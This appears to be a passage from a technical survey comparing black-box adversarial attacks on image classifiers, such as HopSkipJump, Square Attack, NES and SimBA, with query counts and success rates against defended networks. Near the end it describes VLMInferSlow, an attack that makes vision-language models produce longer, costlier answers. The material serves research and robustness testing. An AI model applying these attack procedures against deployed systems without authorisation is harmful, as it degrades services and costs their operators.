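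In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 using 100 ImageNet images, the median l_2 distance after 5,000 queries was 2.30, compared with 13.91 for OPT and 31.95 for Boundary Attack. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median of 10.95 even after 20,000 queries.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that HopSkipJump was slightly faster than Sign-OPT at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended with smaller changes to the input. They attribute this to a larger variance in HopSkipJump's one-point estimate. But both methods use one label per direction, and near the boundary the labels are roughly balanced, so they have little constant offset to inflate the variance.

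Another explanation is geometric. Near the closest boundary point, the normal lies almost along the line to the original image, and moving along that line does not help find a better direction. HopSkipJump estimates the whole normal, while Sign-OPT compares points at equal distances from the original, so it measures only the useful component, which is perpendicular to that line.

Both methods depend on binary search, which can go wrong when labels are random. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had to stop the search at a coarser threshold of 0.01 to keep HopSkipJump stable against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. *PopSkipJump* (2021) extends the attack to classifiers with random outputs. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also suggest that a defender could limit queries near the boundary, or return "unknown" for low-confidence inputs.

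### What happens to the budget

Attacks with score access usually keep the image inside a fixed norm ball and search for a wrong label. Boundary methods reverse the two conditions and solve

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to x′ being misclassified.

In a worked example of one step, the original input is (1, 0), and the label is wrong when x_1² + 3x_2 is below zero. If the attacker starts from (1, −1), binary search towards the original finds the boundary at (1, −0.333). A step of length 0.333 along the exact normal to the boundary then leads to (0.815, −0.611), which is still misclassified. Searching back towards the original gives (0.915, −0.279), which reduces the distance from the original from 0.333 to 0.292. The smallest possible distance is 0.284.

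HopSkipJump still projects the image onto a norm ball, but the radius is not fixed in advance. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest radius at which the projected image is still misclassified.

The budget ε then only determines when to stop, since the attack has succeeded once the distance is at most ε. In the ResNet-50 tests, the median l_∞ distance for untargeted attacks was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, well within a budget of 0.05. For targeted attacks it was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, so more than half of them would have failed under that budget.

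Because every intermediate result is misclassified, a success rate means little without a distance threshold. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful if its l_2 distance is below √(0.001d). On Inception-v3 this is 16.4, about four times the budget of 4 used in the score-based tests.

### Recent improvements

*GuidedRay* (2026) sorts most later label-only attacks into three groups: boundary estimation (like HopSkipJump), direction optimisation (like OPT), and methods that exploit the boundary's geometry. Many of the improvements to these attacks also helped score-based attacks. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum to Sign-OPT's estimator to produce ARS-OPT. The table gives the average l_2 distortions they report on 1,000 ImageNet images with the Inception-v4 network.

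| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| HopSkipJump in a smaller space (QEBA) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| ARS-OPT with two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

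Momentum helped the targeted attack but not the untargeted one after 10,000 queries. Reducing the search space had a larger effect in both cases. Surrogate gradients helped most in untargeted attacks, perhaps because targeted attacks depend on the boundary with one particular class, where the surrogate model is a less reliable guide.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method converges at a rate of 1/T², but the proof assumes that D is smooth and convex. D depends only on the direction of θ, so it is constant along every ray from the origin. A smooth function with that property cannot be convex around any point where its gradient is nonzero, so the theorem does not cover the attack's objective.

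*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that attacks which try to recover a continuous gradient still struggle in large search spaces, particularly under the l_∞ norm.

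## Do gradient estimates beat random search?

In 2021 Qin and colleagues wrote that zeroth-order optimisation "has become the mainstream of black-box attacks". The rest of their paper supports this if it means that most attacks estimate gradients, but not if it means that those attacks perform best. They follow the sentence with a list of attacks that use the Gaussian estimator, but elsewhere they call Square Attack, which uses random search, the state of the art.

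*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how many attacks use each approach. Under the benchmark's classification, 14 of its 29 attacks that query the target estimate gradients, 10 use random search, and 5 combine queries with a surrogate model.

### How random search works

Random search proposes a change δ to the current image, queries the result, and keeps the change only if the loss falls:

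x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + δ) if f(Π(x_t + δ)) < f(x_t), and x_{t+1} = x_t otherwise.

Each proposal takes one query, because the attacker already knows f(x_t). The attacker never computes a slope.

On its own, this rule wastes information. Suppose the loss is linear and every proposal is a short step of fixed length in a random direction. About half of the proposals raise the loss and the attacker discards them, whereas a gradient estimate would reverse them. Random search also gives a barely useful step the same weight as a very useful one. After Q queries, the typical cosine between the total change and the downhill direction is

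√(Q/(πd)), compared with √(Q/d) for forward differences along many directions.

Random search should therefore need about π times as many queries as gradient estimation. To beat it, random search needs better proposals or longer steps. Longer steps are safer in random search than in a gradient attack, because the attacker tests the step itself instead of extrapolating from a short probe.

### Square Attack

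In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed proposals to suit both image classifiers and the shape of the norm ball. Under an l_∞ budget, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it shifts each colour channel by the full ε, up or down at random.

Each iteration then picks a random position for a square and a random sign for each colour channel. It sets the change to +ε or −ε throughout the square, clips the image to the valid pixel range, and keeps the result if the margin falls. Apart from that clipping, every coordinate of every image the attacker tries is at the edge of its allowed interval.

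The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. At first, each covers 5% of the image, so its sides are 50 pixels long on a 224 by 224 image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, so the sides end up 3 pixels long. The initial area is the only setting the attacker has to choose.

The argument for squares comes from convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the largest number of complete windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none.

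Giving the whole square one sign per colour also exploits the similarity between neighbouring derivatives. Suppose that, in one colour channel, every derivative in a square of side h has size g. Reversing the square's sign changes the loss by about 2εh²g if the derivatives all have the same sign, but only by about 2εhg if their signs are random. For a side of 50 pixels, the first change is about 50 times the second. Real gradients fall between these two cases.

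Andriushchenko and colleagues prove, ignoring projection, that random search on smooth losses reaches points with a small gradient if its proposals are sensitive enough to every possible gradient. The proof does not cover the proposals in their own attack, because derivatives that cancel inside every square would never affect the score. A version that draws each pixel's sign independently satisfies the condition but needs about twice as many queries.

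An l_2 ball has no corners, so the l_2 version instead removes the perturbation from one square and increases it in another, which keeps the total l_2 norm at ε.

### SimBA and SignHunter

SimBA, an l_2 attack, takes its directions from a set of mutually perpendicular vectors, such as single pixels or cosine waves across the image. It tries a small step along one of them and, if the loss does not fall, tries the opposite step. On a linear loss this takes 1.5 queries per direction on average.

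Andriushchenko and colleagues note that SimBA's steps are small and that later steps cannot undo a poor one because all the steps are perpendicular to each other. Perpendicular steps also add up slowly, so using up a budget of 5 with steps of length 0.2 takes 625 accepted steps.

SignHunter, like Square Attack, shifts each pixel by either −ε or +ε. It divides the image into coarse blocks, reverses the sign of a block when this lowers the loss, and then repeats with smaller blocks. Its designers presented this as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient. Qin and colleagues classify it as a search method, while Zheng and colleagues classify it as gradient estimation and rank it best in that group. Any comparison of the two families therefore depends partly on how SignHunter is classified.

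### The gap on an undefended network

Qin and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an undefended ResNet-50, using ImageNet images and an l_∞ budget of 0.05. NES averaged 1,031.9 queries and Square Attack 76.5. Both succeeded on every image, so the averages are directly comparable. NES needed about 13 times as many queries, although the linear calculation favours gradient estimates by a factor of about 3.

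*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) found a similar gap, with 1,406 queries for NES and 74 for Square Attack. Its settings help explain why. NES used 60 samples per step and a step size of 0.005, so the average Square Attack finished soon after NES had taken its first step, which moved each pixel by a tenth of the budget. Square Attack starts with each pixel at the edge of the ball, whereas a pixel in NES would need about 100 steps, or 6,000 queries, to get there because the estimated signs are almost random.

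Andriushchenko and colleagues measured what each part of their design contributes on ResNet-50 with the same budget. Every version in the table succeeded on all images.

| Proposal | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, independent signs | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square, independent signs | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
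| Rectangle, one sign per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square, one sign per colour | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
| Square, one sign per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Random search needed only 401 queries even when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, well below the average for NES in Qin and colleagues' test. These changes have no spatial structure, so this part of the gap probably comes from starting at the edge of the ball and moving pixels by 2ε at a time. The structure of the squares explains the fall from 401 to 73. The stripes matter most for easy images. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the striped starting image alone fooled the network at least half the time.

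*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) tests NES when it, too, starts at the edge of the norm ball. All the attacks in the paper began with a 32 by 32 pattern of Gaussian numbers, enlarged into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and clipped to ±0.05. About 96% of such numbers exceed the limit, so nearly every pixel began with its maximum change. On ResNet-50, NES then had a median of 19 queries, not far from Square Attack's 11. Much of random search's advantage on easy images therefore comes from its starting point, which gradient-estimating attacks can also use.

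Square Attack's lead over gradient estimation is smaller where edges and large blocks help less. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that NES needed two to three times as many queries as Square Attack on the small images of CIFAR-10, compared with 19 times as many on ImageNet. On ResNet-50 with an l_2 budget of 5, Square Attack averaged 1,264 queries, ZO-signSGD 2,070 and the bandit attack 2,308. All three succeeded on more than 96% of images.

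### How far a baseline can move

The performance of NES varies, so it doesn't provide a single baseline for comparison. The table shows results for untargeted l_∞ attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Test | Network | NES failures | Average over successes | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
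| Qiu and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 13.1% | 528 | 1,766 |
| Qiu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10.2% | 533 | 1,496 |
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 1,032 | 1,032 |
| *Random Logit Scaling* | ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 1,406 | 1,463 |

Part of the difference comes from the network, since Inception-v3 resists these attacks better than ResNet-50. But the settings matter too. On Inception-v3, NES failed on 5.1% of images in Qin and colleagues' tests with μ = 0.01 and on 22.8% with μ = 0.05. The second figure is close to the 22.2% that Ilyas and colleagues reported in the paper that introduced the bandit attack. A new attack can look much stronger if its designers compare it with a badly tuned NES.

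Two papers reported very different success rates for NES using the same code. Zheng and colleagues report that NES succeeded on 79% of images with a budget of 32/255, while every other score-based attack in their comparison reached 100%. *Random Logit Scaling* took its NES implementation from their benchmark and reported 99.3% success on ResNet-50 with a budget of only 12.75/255. A smaller budget should make the attack harder, so other settings most likely explain the higher success rate, though other details of the tests may also have differed.

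The perturbation budget ε strongly affects success rates. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, NES succeeded on 36% of images with ε = 0.01, 90% with 0.05 and 99% with 0.09. At the largest budget, its median query count was one. A test at that budget is a poor measure of how well an attack searches, because a random starting point is usually enough.

The choice of images matters less. Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class, and the results hardly changed.

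### When averages mislead

Averaging queries over successes alone favours attacks that fail on difficult images, as the bandit comparison showed. Qiu and colleagues included (1+1)-ES, a plain random search that keeps one candidate and replaces it whenever a random variation does better. On ResNet-50 it averaged 88.5 queries over its successes, compared with 532.9 for NES, but it succeeded on only 70.7% of images, compared with 89.8% for NES. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, (1+1)-ES averages 2,994 and NES 1,496, which reverses the ranking.

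This result also supports the linear calculation, because the gradient estimate beat simple random search when both methods started from the same point and searched the same reduced space. The best method in the test was CMA-ES, which samples 25 candidates at a time and adapts the shape of the distribution it draws them from. It succeeded on 99.9% of images, with an average of 281 queries.

SimBA benefits from the same distortion. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' l_2 tests on Inception-v3, it averaged 651 queries, compared with 1,100 for Square Attack, but it failed on 35.5% of images, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

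### Defended networks

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples. Qin and colleagues compared the undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, under the same l_∞ budget and query limit. The table gives the failure rate, then the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.0%, 1,032 | 72.4%, 2,113 |
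| ZO-signSGD | 23.5%, 2,013 | 81.5%, 1,689 |
| Bandit | 2%, 329 | 41.6%, 1,092 |
| SignHunter | 3%, 264 | 28.9%, 1,523 |
| Square Attack | 0.0%, 77 | 15.9%, 1,109 |

Adversarial training widens the difference in success rates between NES and both Square Attack and SignHunter. On CIFAR-10, against an adversarially trained network, NES failed on 80.7% of images, Square Attack on 49.9% and SignHunter on 47.6%. A likely reason is that the trained network's scores change less for each unit of movement, so the attacker has to move further from the original image. NES moves back and forth inside the norm ball, while Square Attack and SignHunter stay at its corners.

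Long steps also help when a defence makes the gradient uninformative close to the image (gradient masking). Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that was adversarially trained against l_∞ perturbations, but they used an l_2 budget of 2. Square Attack left 16.7% of images correctly classified, while white-box PGD left 59.8% even with 100 random restarts, and the bandit attack left 80.1%.

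NES can beat Square Attack against randomised defences, because a gradient estimate averages many scores before each step. In *Random Logit Scaling*, NES succeeded more often than Square Attack on ResNet-50 under four of six randomised settings. Under the weaker setting of Random Noise Defense, for example, NES succeeded on 97.0% of images and Square Attack on 85.9%. But these attacks used only one answer per query. When Qin and colleagues let each attacker average repeated answers and choose the best probe size, Square Attack failed on 10.1% of images under the defence's stronger setting and NES failed on 24.5%.

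### Borrowing examples from other models

Transfer attacks build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, without querying the target. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *RobustBlack* that these attacks work well between ordinary networks but poorly against adversarially trained ones. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the best pure transfer attack succeeded on 2.9% of images, compared with 16.1% for Square Attack and 43.8% for AutoAttack, which had full access to the network.

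Square Attack's success rate here is far below the 84% implied by Qin and colleagues' test, probably mainly because the budget here was less than a third as large. The networks also came from different sources. A claim that an attack "breaks" a robust network means little unless the budget is given.

Better surrogates can change which attack succeeds more often. Djilani and colleagues also attacked Swin-L, one of the most robust ImageNet networks available. Square Attack succeeded on 8.7% of images. BASES, which reweights several surrogates using the target's outputs, succeeded on only 1.3% with ordinary surrogates and 12.6% with robust ones added. But one of the robust surrogates was a smaller network of the same type and from the same research group as the target, and a real attacker may not have one so similar. Robust surrogates also made attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 much weaker.

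In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, attacks that combine surrogates with queries beat both plain gradient estimation and plain random search. One of the two strongest, PRGF, is a prior-guided gradient estimator, so gradient estimates can compete with the best attacks when a surrogate guides them. Qin and colleagues left these combined attacks out of their tests because surrogates are usually trained on the target's own training data, which real attackers can rarely obtain. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that query counts don't include the work of training the surrogate.

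### Where attackers still estimate gradients

Researchers still use gradient estimation to attack newer systems whose losses are not simple class margins. In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) attack vision-language models, which take an image and generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They try to make the model write much longer answers, which take more time and energy to produce.

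Their objective adds three quantities:

- **Length:** the number of tokens in the answer, which changes only in whole steps and so has no useful derivative.
- **Stopping:** the probability that the model ends its answer, with most of the weight on the final tokens. The attack lowers this probability.
- **Variety:** how evenly the model spreads its probability over the 100 likeliest tokens at each position. A more even spread encourages longer and less predictable text.

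The attack estimates the gradient of the sum with the mirrored NES estimator, takes a raw step, and rescales the change to fit an l_2 budget. The attacker needs the model's token probabilities as well as its output text, so this is a form of score access.

Across four models and two image collections, the attack lengthened answers by 47% to 128%. Random noise and JPEG compression lengthened them by at most 43%, and images from two white-box attacks, tested without access to the target's internals, by at most 18%.

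The estimator suits this problem because smoothing turns jumps in length into a usable slope, and the probability terms still provide information when a small change leaves the length the same. Averaging over many probes also reduces the effect of any single unusual answer. Random search loses an advantage under an l_2 budget, because the l_2 ball lacks the corners that help it so much under l_∞.

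None of this requires a gradient estimate, though. Random search can use the same objective, since it only has to compare two values, and the l_2 version of Square Attack would fit the same budget. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with random search, so their results show that gradient estimation works on these models, but not that it works better. The same is true of the OCR attack, which estimated gradients from the similarity of two texts.
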